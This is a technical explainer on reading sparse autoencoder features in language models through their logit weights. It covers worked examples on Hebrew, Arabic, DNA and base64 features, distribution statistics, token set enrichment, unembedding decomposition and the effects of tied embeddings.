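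In this model, a Chinese feature has its largest weights on the East Asian full stop and on bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improve the predictions. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on tokens in Arabic script. Those weights either have almost no effect on the predictions or make them worse. A reader who saw only the feature's top tokens would probably take it for an Arabic feature. The interpretation of the Hebrew feature is better supported because the tokens it promotes match the text it fires on.

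### Checking the effect on the Arabic feature

The most detailed tests of whether logit weights translate into real effects are on the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, which behaves much like the Hebrew one. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which it is active, rising from 25% where it is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Its correlation with the text score is 0.74. Its misses included five examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", where another Arabic feature was active instead.

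Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights could exaggerate what this feature does: the weights might be too small to matter, other features might already rule out Arabic tokens wherever this one fires, or the fixed scaling that stands in for the final layer norm might be a poor approximation. Running the actual model addresses all three because it includes the feature's real activations, the other features and the true layer norm.

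The first check was ablation. The researchers ran the model on a passage up to the MLP layer, subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the MLP activations at every token, and completed the run. This left the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Attention comes before the MLP in this model, so removing the feature at one position can affect only the prediction at that position.

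In a short passage where the feature was on at every token, removing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. Passages where the activation was about half as high showed the same pattern with smaller effects. In the examples shown, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

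For the second check, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and fixed the feature at its highest observed activation. The model then generated text consistent with interpreting it as an Arabic script feature. Ablation had shown that the feature matters where it naturally fires, and this test showed that it can also change the model's output in a passage with no Arabic. The maximum activation is rare, though, so we can't learn much from this test about the feature's usual influence. The paper does not describe these checks in the same detail for Hebrew, although its online viewer includes ablation results for every feature.

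### Why the DNA and base64 features look different

| Feature | Correlation with text score | Activation correlation with match in model B | Promoted tokens in the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew, A/1/416 | 0.55 | 0.92 | Separate second mode |
| Arabic, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 0.91 | Separate second mode |
| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Separate second mode |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Second mode that blends into the main one |

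The DNA feature responds to long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and the tokens it promotes most are all made up of these letters, such as AGT and GCC. When the feature and the text score disagreed, the feature was usually right. For example, the score doesn't count "TGG AGT" as DNA because of the space, but the feature still fires on it.

The feature also fires on the last characters of the notation 5'-, which marks one end of a DNA strand and often comes just before a sequence. Judged by the feature's effect on the output, this firing is correct because DNA comes next, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed. Someone who labelled the feature "DNA sequences" from its activating text would count the firing as an error, because no DNA has appeared yet.

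The base64 feature has no clean gap between the tokens it promotes and the rest. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to base64's use of ordinary Latin letters and digits, which means some of its tokens appear in other text much more often than others do. The token "fr", for instance, is also an abbreviation for French. Tokens of Arabic script, by contrast, almost never occur outside Arabic text.

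Because a feature adds to the logits, the ideal weight for a token is roughly the logarithm of how much more common the token is in the feature's context than elsewhere. In random base64, a given pair of characters has a probability of 1 in 4,096. If "fr" made up 1 in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, its ideal weight would be about ln(10,000/4,096), or 0.9. If "Gp" made up 1 in 10 million, its ideal weight would be about 7.8. Other tokens' weights would be spread between these values, and the lower ones would be indistinguishable from interference.

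Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model. In the first, every real connection was equally important. In the second, they drew the strengths of the intended connections at random between 0 and 1, and the weaker ones were similar in size to the interference weights. A cutoff that removed all the interference would also have removed real effects. So for a feature like base64, the size of a logit weight alone doesn't show whether the feature is meant to promote the token.

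One of the dictionary's three base64 features fires mainly on digits. It promotes nearly the same tokens as the feature that fires on letters, but with much lower weights for digits. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits, such as 8 and 9, into a single token, 89, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The activating text alone would not have shown that the model had learned this.

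### Are output effects independent evidence?

Bricken and colleagues rely heavily on the fact that the autoencoder never sees the model's output. It could have found patterns in the activations that reflect the text but that the model never uses. Such features should promote tokens that look random. The tokens promoted by the features it found generally make sense, so the researchers conclude that the model uses these features.

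Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives the best support for this argument. In the smallest one, with 512 features, the feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general terms such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". A dictionary with 16,384 features has narrower versions. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for the physics of gravitation and fields promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The autoencoder split the feature according to patterns in the activations, and the narrower features promote tokens that fit their subjects.

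Sensible outputs are good evidence that the model uses a direction, but they don't show whether the dictionary has divided the model's features correctly. The smallest dictionary has one base64 feature, the next has three, and larger ones have many more, yet the single broad feature already promotes sensible base64 tokens, such as Qg and zA.

The input and output sides are also related in the text. Hebrew usually follows Hebrew, so a label that correctly describes when a feature fires will often also describe what it promotes. Agreement between the two sides is therefore easy to predict for features that track a language or a format. It is more impressive for a feature like the one for "the" in mathematics, whose promoted tokens differ from the tokens it fires on.

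### The shuffled model and the 74% test

As a control, the researchers shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps the individual values but destroys what the model has learned. Then they trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the dictionary's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them.

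The usual automatic test, in which Claude wrote feature descriptions and used them to predict activations, missed the difference and produced a higher median score for the shuffled model than for the real one. Single-token features are very easy to describe, and the shuffled model had more of them. Human raters scored the real model higher, partly because the rating scale included points for sensible promoted tokens.

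Later work found the same weakness in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that labels often scored similarly for trained and randomized versions, especially in the larger models. They write that the scores in the 2023 study did separate the two, but the 2023 study's appendix reports the opposite for the automated scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Labels scored 0.87 for these restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good input-side label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

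Bricken and colleagues also tested the descriptions against the model's output. For each feature, they gave Claude the description and 100 tokens, half of them random and half from roughly the 10th to the 60th highest logit weights, and asked whether each token could plausibly come next after the feature fired. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons. The median for the shuffled model was 50%, the same as guessing. Unlike the activation scores, this test clearly separated the real model from the shuffled one.

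Shuffling also scrambled the unembedding, so any direction in the shuffled model has essentially random logit weights, and a score near 50% was inevitable. The shuffled result therefore confirms only that Claude was not getting answers right for some unrelated reason. The comparison with neurons is more informative, because both sets of logit weights come from the same trained matrices.

A bigger problem is that Claude saw each feature's highest and lowest tokens, along with the activating text, when it wrote the descriptions. The researchers left the top ten tokens out of the test for this reason, but that only partly solves the problem. If the top ten are Hebrew letters, the description will probably mention Hebrew, and the next fifty are likely to be Hebrew too. The 74% therefore shows that descriptions fit a feature's promoted tokens, but not how well descriptions based on activating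 text alone would have predicted them.

The test may be too harsh in another respect. The feature for "pone" strongly promotes only the full stop, which would normally be among the ten tokens left out. The fifty "correct" tokens for such a feature are mostly interference, so even a perfect description would score close to 50%.

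## Reading the token list and the whole distribution

The quickest way to read a feature's logit weights is to look at the ten tokens with the highest values, out of 50,257 in GPT-2 small. Even a random direction has a top ten, and for a feature like the one for "pone", nine of the ten are mostly interference. The list also doesn't show how much higher its tokens' values are than those of the rest of the vocabulary.

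A list of ten tokens often contains fewer than ten distinct words. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a common word can have four tokens: "on", "On", and both again with a leading space. In the open model Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues found a stronger version of this problem when they ranked the vocabulary by alignment with the "bug" row of the unembedding minus the "insect" row. The top twelve tokens were nearly all spellings of "bug". Words that reveal the software sense, such as "glitch" and "flaw", came just below, with roughly half the alignment of the top tokens. For "bug" minus "error", even the top 30 contained only variants of the two words.

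A reader can also miss a real pattern. The graduate students who annotated token lists for Geva and colleagues spent an average of 8.5 minutes per vector, because many tokens were word fragments or had several meanings.

### Three statistics for the shape

A histogram of all the weights shows what the list leaves out, and three statistics summarise its shape. If $w_t$ is the logit weight of token $t$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\mu$ is the mean weight, they are

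$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{V}\textstyle\sum_t (w_t-\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{skewness} = \tfrac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\tfrac{w_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \tfrac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\tfrac{w_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4.$$

The standard deviation $s$ measures spread. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right, among promoted tokens, and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme tokens. A normal distribution (a bell curve) has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3.

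The table gives these values for some invented histograms. Each starts as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a fixed amount is then added to the weights of some tokens in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

| Tokens raised | Amount added | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 1.14 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 tokens | 20 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 17.7 |
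| 34% | 3 | 1.74 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 66% | 3 | 1.74 | −0.37 | 2.3 |

The second row has a small second mode, like the Hebrew feature. Five very strongly promoted tokens barely change the spread but greatly increase the kurtosis. Splitting the vocabulary into two large groups increases the spread and lowers the kurtosis below 3.

Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it uses fourth powers. One token 20 standard deviations from the mean adds about 3 to the kurtosis, so a single token that rarely appeared in training could double the kurtosis of a bell curve. It makes sense to remove such tokens first. Shifting all the weights or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change skewness or kurtosis, so most disagreements about normalisation don't affect them, though the standard deviation does depend on the scale.

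### Prediction, suppression and partition

Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to sort the MLP neurons of GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons raise a coherent set of tokens and leave most others alone, which gives high kurtosis and positive skewness. One of them promotes whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, presumably as years. Suppression neurons lower a set of tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis, and have high kurtosis with negative skewness. Partition neurons have a wide spread of effects and divide the vocabulary, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

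In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin applied the same idea to sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most histograms looked like a bell curve with some outliers. In feature 6649, a typical example, the highest tokens relate to statistics and the lowest have no clear theme. Features with very high kurtosis and a small spread promote only a few tokens, and the most extreme cases seem to close a bracket or a quotation. Prediction features, which have high skewness and a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07, promote larger sets, such as digits or verbs of a particular form.

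Partition features have a wider spread, positive skewness and low kurtosis, and the clearest ones have two humps. The researchers were surprised to find that the humps corresponded to whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. Feature 4467 shows why the token list is not enough. Its function is not obvious from its Neuronpedia page, but when Bloom and Lin drew separate histograms for tokens with and without a leading space, they saw that the feature promotes the tokens without one. It therefore favours continuing the current word or adding punctuation over starting a new word.

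Bloom and Lin's suppression features are harder to classify. They have negative skewness but low kurtosis, unlike Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons, and Bloom and Lin were not sure that they differ from partition features. About 66% of GPT-2's tokens start with a space. As the last two rows of the table show, a feature that raises these tokens has negative skewness, while one that raises the other 34% has positive skewness, and both have the same low kurtosis. Some of the "suppression" features may therefore be partition features that favour the larger group. Layer 8 of 12 may also be too early for many true suppression features, since Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons become common only at the very end of the network.

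Bloom and Lin give no exact cutoffs for their types and did not count the features in each. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets cutoffs for neurons, but they are conventions. Its variance threshold of 0.0007 is the value that yields 1,000 partition neurons. Its kurtosis threshold, about 231 above the normal curve's 3, is high enough to keep the types from overlapping. These cutoffs would not carry over to logit weights, because the paper calculates variance and kurtosis from cosine similarities between a neuron's output and the token rows.

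The same work found that the sign of the skewness does not distinguish prediction from suppression in gated neurons, a design common in recent models. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, and the neuron then suppresses the tokens with positive weights. Sparse autoencoder features don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

Even a correct classification doesn't show when the neuron or feature is active. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, such as those that suppress years, fire far more often when the next token belongs to the suppressed set, though one might expect the opposite. They suggest that these neurons correct other neurons' predictions where a year is plausible but not certain.

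A neuron with a very narrow histogram can still affect the model's predictions. In GPT-2 medium, the neuron with the smallest spread of logit weights has one of the largest weight vectors in the model. When the researchers set its activation high, the final layer norm divided the residual stream by a much larger number. This shrank the gaps between logits and made the model less certain, but hardly changed the order of the tokens. Logit weights don't capture this effect because they are calculated as if that divisor were constant.

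### Token set enrichment

Feature 4467 became readable only after someone guessed the right property to split the tokens by. Bloom and Lin's token set enrichment analysis tests many such guesses. They borrowed the method from genetics, where *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to interpret long lists of genes ranked by how much their activity differs between two groups of samples. There, too, reading only the top of the list can mislead. In two lung cancer studies the researchers compared, only 12 genes appeared in both lists of the 100 most associated with poor outcomes. But each study's 100 genes were strongly concentrated near the top of the other study's complete ranking.

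The method starts with a library of token sets, such as all digits or all past participles. For each feature, we rank the whole vocabulary by logit weight and go through it from the top. For each set, a running sum rises at every token in the set and falls at every other token, with step sizes chosen so that it ends at zero. The enrichment score is the sum's value at its farthest point from zero, so it can be positive or negative. A high positive score means that the set is concentrated among the tokens the feature promotes. We then plot the scores for all features and sets, and inspect the outliers by drawing separate histograms of logit weights for tokens inside and outside the set.

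Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and the set contains its four Hebrew ones. With equal steps, each Hebrew token adds 1/4 and each other token subtracts 1/6. With weighted steps, each Hebrew token adds the absolute value of its logit weight divided by the sum of those values across the set, which is 5.5 here.

| Rank | Token | Logit weight | In the set | Sum, equal steps | Sum, weighted steps |
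|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ש | 2.2 | yes | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | \xd7 | 2.0 | yes | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 3 | "zA" | 1.1 | no | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 4 | מ | 0.8 | yes | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 5 | "dog" | 0.3 | no | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 6 | "of" | 0.1 | no | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 7 | "ran" | 0 | no | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 8 | "." | −0.3 | no | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 9 | "the" | −0.4 | no | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 10 | ץ | −0.5 | yes | 0 | 0 |

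The score is 0.58 with equal steps and 0.76 with weighted ones. Subramanian and colleagues call the set members at or before the peak the leading edge, because they account for the score. With equal steps, the leading edge is ש, \xd7 and מ. It does not include ץ, a letter that appears only at the ends of words.

The original version of the gene method used equal steps and gave high scores to sets bunched near the middle of the list. The p-value of one such set rose from 0.023 to 0.54 when the researchers switched to weighted steps. For logit weights, though, the weighted steps depend on where zero is, so we need to centre the weights first.

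A score of 0.58 could plausibly be due to chance, since with equal steps 31 of the 210 possible four-token sets, about 15%, would score at least as high. A real vocabulary would allow a much stronger test, but comparing the score with those of randomly drawn token sets would then be misleading. Subramanian and colleagues warn that the equivalent shortcut for genes ignores the correlations between genes and can produce false positives.

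The same should be true of tokens. Suppose 300 Hebrew tokens have unembedding rows of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between any two. A random direction will typically shift the set's average weight by half a standard deviation. If the tokens were independent, the typical shift would be only 0.06. Almost any direction would therefore appear to promote or suppress Hebrew. A fairer baseline is the same set's score for random directions, or for the other features in the dictionary.

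Bloom and Lin skipped significance tests and looked at the top three features for each set. They noticed that some sets consistently scored higher than others and did not think set size explained the difference. Shared components in the token rows would have this effect.

### What the sets revealed

Bloom and Lin ran the analysis on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which favours prediction features over suppression ones. The list of top tokens for feature 89 suggested that it promotes tokens made of a space and two capital letters. But the feature scored highly for the set of all 2,775 tokens in capitals, and the split histogram showed that it promotes many of them, whatever their length. In actual text, the feature also seemed to improve predictions of longer tokens in capitals, so the broader description fits better.

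A poor token set can make a feature look less consistent than it is. Among the verb sets, feature 5382 had the highest score, for verbs ending in "-ing". It did not promote some tokens in that set, such as "Viking", "Ring" and "String", but these did not belong there. The software that sorted the vocabulary into parts of speech had misclassified them. Feature 18206 promotes girls' names, including "Nicole" and "Louise", which were missing from the researchers' list of the 300 most common.

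Overlapping sets cause a different error. Most English verbs use the same form, such as "walked", for the past tense and the past participle, so an isolated token could be either. Feature 18006 scored highly for both sets, but that doesn't establish that it has two functions. Only verbs with two distinct forms could show which set the feature promotes. If it promoted "began" and "saw" but not "begun" and "seen", it would be a past-tense feature. Bloom and Lin did not run this check.

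A Hebrew feature would raise the same problem with a set of all non-Latin tokens, because the Hebrew tokens alone could give that set a high score. To find out whether the feature promotes other scripts, we would have to remove the Hebrew tokens and score the rest. Comparing leading edges also helps. Subramanian and colleagues had three gene sets with leading edges of 16, 11 and 13 genes. The same four genes appeared in all three leading edges, which pointed to a single shared process.

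### Guarding against imaginary themes

People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so a description needs a control. The simplest is to mix in lists from random directions and have someone describe them all without knowing which are real. Geva and colleagues' experiment with random vectors also shows which themes deserve more trust. In GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the real vectors' top tokens to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. The difference came from themes based on meaning, which covered 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens and 4% of the random vectors'. Other themes, mainly grammatical patterns, covered about 12% in both cases. The experiment used only ten random vectors, and a pattern needed just 4 of 30 tokens, but a list that seems to share only a part of speech is probably weak evidence.

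We can also test a description on held-out tokens by writing it from the top 30 tokens, then using it to pick out the tokens ranked 31 to 100 from a mixture with random ones. The held-out tokens should not include other spellings of words in the top 30, or the test will be too easy. This test could have shown that "two capitals after a space" was too narrow a description of feature 89, because the feature also promotes many longer tokens.

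The person or model writing the description should also not see the input-side label. Someone who knows that a feature fires on Hebrew will tend to notice two Hebrew letters in a list of twenty tokens and overlook the rest. If the description is based on the tokens alone, its agreement with the input-side label is informative.

He and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind on the features of the unembedding described below. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the top 20 tokens of 91 features, without the existing labels, and asked it to classify each list as coherent, mixed or only a matter of token form, such as capitalisation. Three separate runs gave the same classification for 93.4% of the features. The majority classification matched an author's rating for 81.8% of them, and in most of the disagreements the model called the list coherent and the author did not. None of the lists came from random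 directions, so the test shows that the model is consistent but not that it can recognise noise.

### Splitting the unembedding into features

Token lists and token sets both treat the token as the basic unit, which is why spelling variants and words with several senses cause trouble. Sparse Readout Prism, the method that He and colleagues introduced, breaks tokens down further. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, so that each row becomes

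$$u_t = \mu_U + \sum_k z_{tk}\, q_k + r_t.$$

Here $\mu_U$ is the mean row, $q_k$ is the direction of readout feature $k$, $z_{tk}$ is the amount of that feature in token $t$'s row, and $r_t$ is the part of the row that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the main dictionaries, each row uses at most 256 of tens of thousands of features. In the model Ministral-3-8B, for example, the score for "worst" depends on separate features for superlatives and badness.

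If $h$ is the vector that the unembedding receives, the difference between two tokens' logits is then

$$h \cdot (u_A - u_B) = \sum_k (z_{Ak} - z_{Bk})\,(h \cdot q_k) + h \cdot (r_A - r_B).$$

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The readout features contribute 20.43 to this difference, leaving a remainder of −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects.

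The same algebra works for logit weights if we replace $h$ with a feature's decoder direction. If the Hebrew tokens' rows share a readout feature for the script, one dot product could explain most of the second mode in the Hebrew histogram. However, He and colleagues tested hidden states, not decoder directions.

The method was tested on 8,009 logit differences from six models. A reconstruction counted as a success if it favoured the right token and its error was less than half the true difference. Success rates ranged from 71.6% to 81.2%, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points above the best simpler method for each model. The median error was 10.1%. In a control on five models, shuffling the features among the tokens reduced success rates from 66–78% to below 10%.

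The average error was about 0.7 logits whether the true difference was large or small, so the success rate was only 23% for the closest pairs, compared with 97% for those with the widest gaps. In the small model Gemma-4-E2B, the reconstructed matrix explained 83% of the variance in the rows but kept the same top token only 33% of the time.

The method can also separate the senses of a word, even though they share the same row. He and colleagues took sentences containing ambiguous words and picked eight readout features for each sense. The contributions of these features identified the right sense in new sentences with 80% to 92% accuracy in three models, compared with about 41% when the researchers shuffled the training labels. The whole vector gave 92% to 97%, so the few features kept most of the information.

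Individual readout features are less stable than these results suggest. When the researchers trained three dictionaries on Qwen3.5-2B from different random starts, the third recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens that the other two both linked to one side of a comparison. But the full groups of tokens overlapped by only about a fifth to a quarter, and in the wider dictionaries, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of just over 0.3. A readout feature therefore belongs to one dictionary, much like a feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

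He and colleagues also compared lenses that first apply a learned map to an intermediate state and then decode it into tokens. Given a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English text produced "London" from a state in Qwen3.5-9B, and one fitted on Chinese text produced 伦敦, the Chinese for London. The same readout feature contributed most to both tokens' scores. When such English and Chinese lenses disagreed, they shared a main feature 44% of the time in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. The language of the top tokens can therefore depend on the text used to fit the lens. Plain logit weights avoid this problem because they involve no fitting.

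In a final test, the researchers removed single readout directions from the vector $h$ and recomputed the scores. The features' contributions explained 83% to 93% of the variance in the resulting changes, compared with at most 6% for random features. In the Qwen models, the actual changes were a third to two thirds larger than the contributions. In the two models the researchers examined further, this was because the directions overlap. The test altered only the input to the unembedding, so it does not show what would happen if a feature were missing earlier in the model.

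## How far the reading holds at different layers

Logit weights leave out everything that later layers do with a feature. In a model with dozens of layers, ignoring those effects is reasonable for features near the output but doubtful for features near the input.

### What later layers do to a feature's direction

The assumption can fail badly in the toy model from the worked example. Suppose an early feature adds the direction (0, 0, 1) to the residual stream. Its logit weights are 1 for "the" and ".", −1 for "dog" and 0 for the two Hebrew tokens, so it looks like an English feature. Suppose also that a later MLP layer adds (1.6, 1.2, −1) for each unit of this direction. The total change to the stream is then (1.6, 1.2, 0), which raises the logit of ש by 4.4 and that of \xd7 by 4.0. The feature strongly promotes the Hebrew tokens even though its logit weights for them are 0.

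*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer. For a given token, features were often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. If directions kept their meaning throughout the model, a feature active at one layer should have stayed active in later ones. Features did stay active across more layers in larger models. Correcting for changes of coordinates between layers did not clearly make features stay active for longer, so such changes are probably not the whole explanation.

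Some directions hardly affect the output on average. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) computed the average effect of small changes at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on the final residual stream and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. A feature outside those directions may still matter in particular contexts, for instance by influencing attention or activating later features, but it doesn't promote a fixed set of tokens.

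### How many features name tokens at each depth

To find out where features line up with tokens, Liu and Deng computed two lists of scores for every feature in dictionaries for three models:

$$l_E^i = W_E\, w_i, \qquad l_U^i = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(d_i).$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding table, with one row per token. The first list scores the input tokens that the encoder direction recognises. The second contains logit weights. Three metrics then measure whether the tokens at the top of a list belong together:

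- Spelling similarity compares each pair of tokens in the top ten. It is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
- Cosine similarity compares the same pairs by their embeddings.
- Entropy measures how evenly a softmax over the top 100 scores spreads its probability. It is 0 if one token gets everything and ln 100, or 4.605, if all 100 get the same.

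Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if it passes the cutoffs for all three metrics. The metrics have no natural gap between good and bad values, so they set each cutoff at the metric's median in one layer and applied it to the whole model.

| Projection | Model | Layer used for cutoffs | Minimum spelling similarity | Minimum cosine similarity | Maximum entropy | Mean share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
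| Decoder–unembedding | Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 24.0% |
| Decoder–unembedding | Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 25.6% |
| Decoder–unembedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 20.8% |
| Encoder–embedding | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 4.605 | 24.7% |
| Encoder–embedding | Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 4.605 | 25.2% |
| Encoder–embedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 4.598 | 8.9% |

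The averages obscure opposite trends across layers. In both Gemma models, the share of features that pass on the decoder side is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, the decoder-side share starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the final layer, while the encoder-side share starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model.

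These trends are more reliable than the percentages. Moving the cutoffs from the median to the 25th percentile roughly doubles the Gemma decoder averages, to about 50%, and moving them to the 75th percentile cuts the averages to about 10%. The decoder-side curves keep almost the same shape, with rank correlations of at least 0.95 with the original curves. The encoder-side curves are less stable, with correlations as low as 0.72.

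The entropy test also requires different degrees of concentration for decoders and encoders. For the Gemma decoders, a passing list has its weight concentrated on the equivalent of about two tokens. The encoder cutoffs are practically at the maximum possible entropy, so a feature can pass with almost equal scores for all 100 tokens. Liu and Deng normalise only the decoder direction, and smaller scores make a softmax flatter.

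Spelling similarity is a poor test of whether a Hebrew feature is coherent. On Neuronpedia, the top ten tokens of one Hebrew feature in Google's Gemma-3-4B are seven single letters and three two-letter strings, each preceded by a space. Their average similarity is 0.44 if the space counts as a character, which would pass easily, but only 0.04 if it doesn't, even though the feature is equally coherent either way. English features have an advantage on this test because a word, its plural and its capitalised form are spelled similarly.

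As a check, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged whether each feature's top five tokens shared a coherent meaning, without being given the classification from the three metrics. Its judgments matched that classification in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and projection. This is good agreement, but the comparison included only the easy cases, which were features that passed all three tests or failed all three.

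### Tied embeddings and the echo of the current token

The high share at the start of the Gemma models is surprising, because the first layers come before most of the computation that predicts the next token. A likely reason is that Gemma has tied embeddings, meaning that the same matrix supplies each token's starting vector and scores it as a possible next token.

We can see the consequence by tying the toy model's embeddings. When the current token is ש, the residual stream starts at that token's row, (2, 1, 0). An autoencoder trained to reconstruct this vector may learn a feature whose decoder direction points the same way, about (0.89, 0.45, 0) when scaled to length one. To get the feature's logit weights, we multiply this direction by the unembedding matrix, which contains the same row. The weights are 2.24 for ש, 1.79 for \xd7, −0.45 for "the", −0.22 for "." and 0 for "dog".

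The feature appears to predict ש, although it only records that the current token is ש. Its weights are nearly identical to those of the toy model's original Hebrew feature, which were 2.2, 2.0, −0.4, −0.3 and 0. We couldn't tell the two apart from their token lists.

Real features show this echo too. GPT-2 small has tied embeddings, and Neuronpedia lists a feature from its residual stream before the first block, where attention has not yet brought in any context. The feature is labelled "terms related to Hebrew language and culture", and its top two tokens are " Hebrew", with a weight of 3.38, and " Torah", at 2.61, even though the word "Hebrew" rarely follows itself. Neuronpedia lists a similar feature at layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, labelled "references to Israel and Jewish identity", which promotes " Jewish", " Hebrew" and " Israel".

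The direct path also can't represent word order when the input and output embeddings are tied. Leaving aside normalisation, the score for token $b$ after token $a$ is $w_b \cdot w_a$, which is also the score for $a$ after $b$. "Barack" after "Obama" therefore gets the same logit as "Obama" after "Barack". Later layers have to correct this, so the total effect of a feature that records the current token can be very different from its logit weights.

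An untied model has separate rows for reading and scoring each token, so the row used to read a token need not raise that token's score. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the two rows for each token in an untied version of the open model OLMo-1B. Their average cosine similarity was 0.012, so they were almost perpendicular on average. Llama-3.1-8B is also untied, which fits its near-zero share of semantic features on the decoder side in early layers.

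Llama is the only untied model in Liu and Deng's comparison, and its dictionaries also differ from Gemma's in size and training. The contrast therefore supports the explanation but does not establish that tying is the cause.

Tying can also produce a false reading in the other direction. Late in a tied model, a feature may respond to a residual stream that is about to produce "Hebrew". Multiplying its encoder direction by the embedding table would then wrongly suggest that it recognises "Hebrew" as an input. Gemma's encoder-side curve rises again in the last layers, while Llama's does not. In Gemma, a feature's encoder and decoder directions are also fairly parallel, so the two token lists come from nearly the same calculation, which accounts for part of their agreement.

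Lopardo and colleagues found that a tied model's shared matrix is closer to an output matrix than to an input matrix. They fitted a linear map from each matrix of the untied OLMo-1B to the single matrix of a tied version. The average similarity after mapping was 0.719 for the output matrix and 0.525 for the input matrix. The two models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, but in a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia, the shared matrix was also closer to the output matrix. This seems to be because the output side has more influence on the shared matrix early in training. Even at layer 0, a tied model's features are therefore built from vectors that training shaped mainly for prediction, which may help their token lists look sensible.

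We can detect an echo in a feature about the word "Hebrew" by checking which tokens follow that word in real text. This check works less well for a feature about Hebrew script, because Hebrew letters usually do follow Hebrew letters. In a tied model, a column of Hebrew letters could therefore be either a prediction or an echo.

### Does removing a semantic feature change its token?

Liu and Deng tested their classification by ablation. For each sampled layer of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they drew 100 semantic features and took the text that activated each one most strongly, cut off at the token where the activation peaked. They set each feature to zero and recorded how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed a feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, but failed all three tests.

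The semantic feature caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. In Gemma, the median for the semantic features was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. In Llama, it grew from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30.

These large effects show that the token lists have some connection with what the model does. But Liu and Deng report absolute changes, so a rise in the token's logit would have counted in the test's favour as much as the fall that logit weights predict when the feature is removed. An echo could also pass the test, because removing it takes away its direct contribution to the current token's logit, even if that token is a bad guess for the next one.

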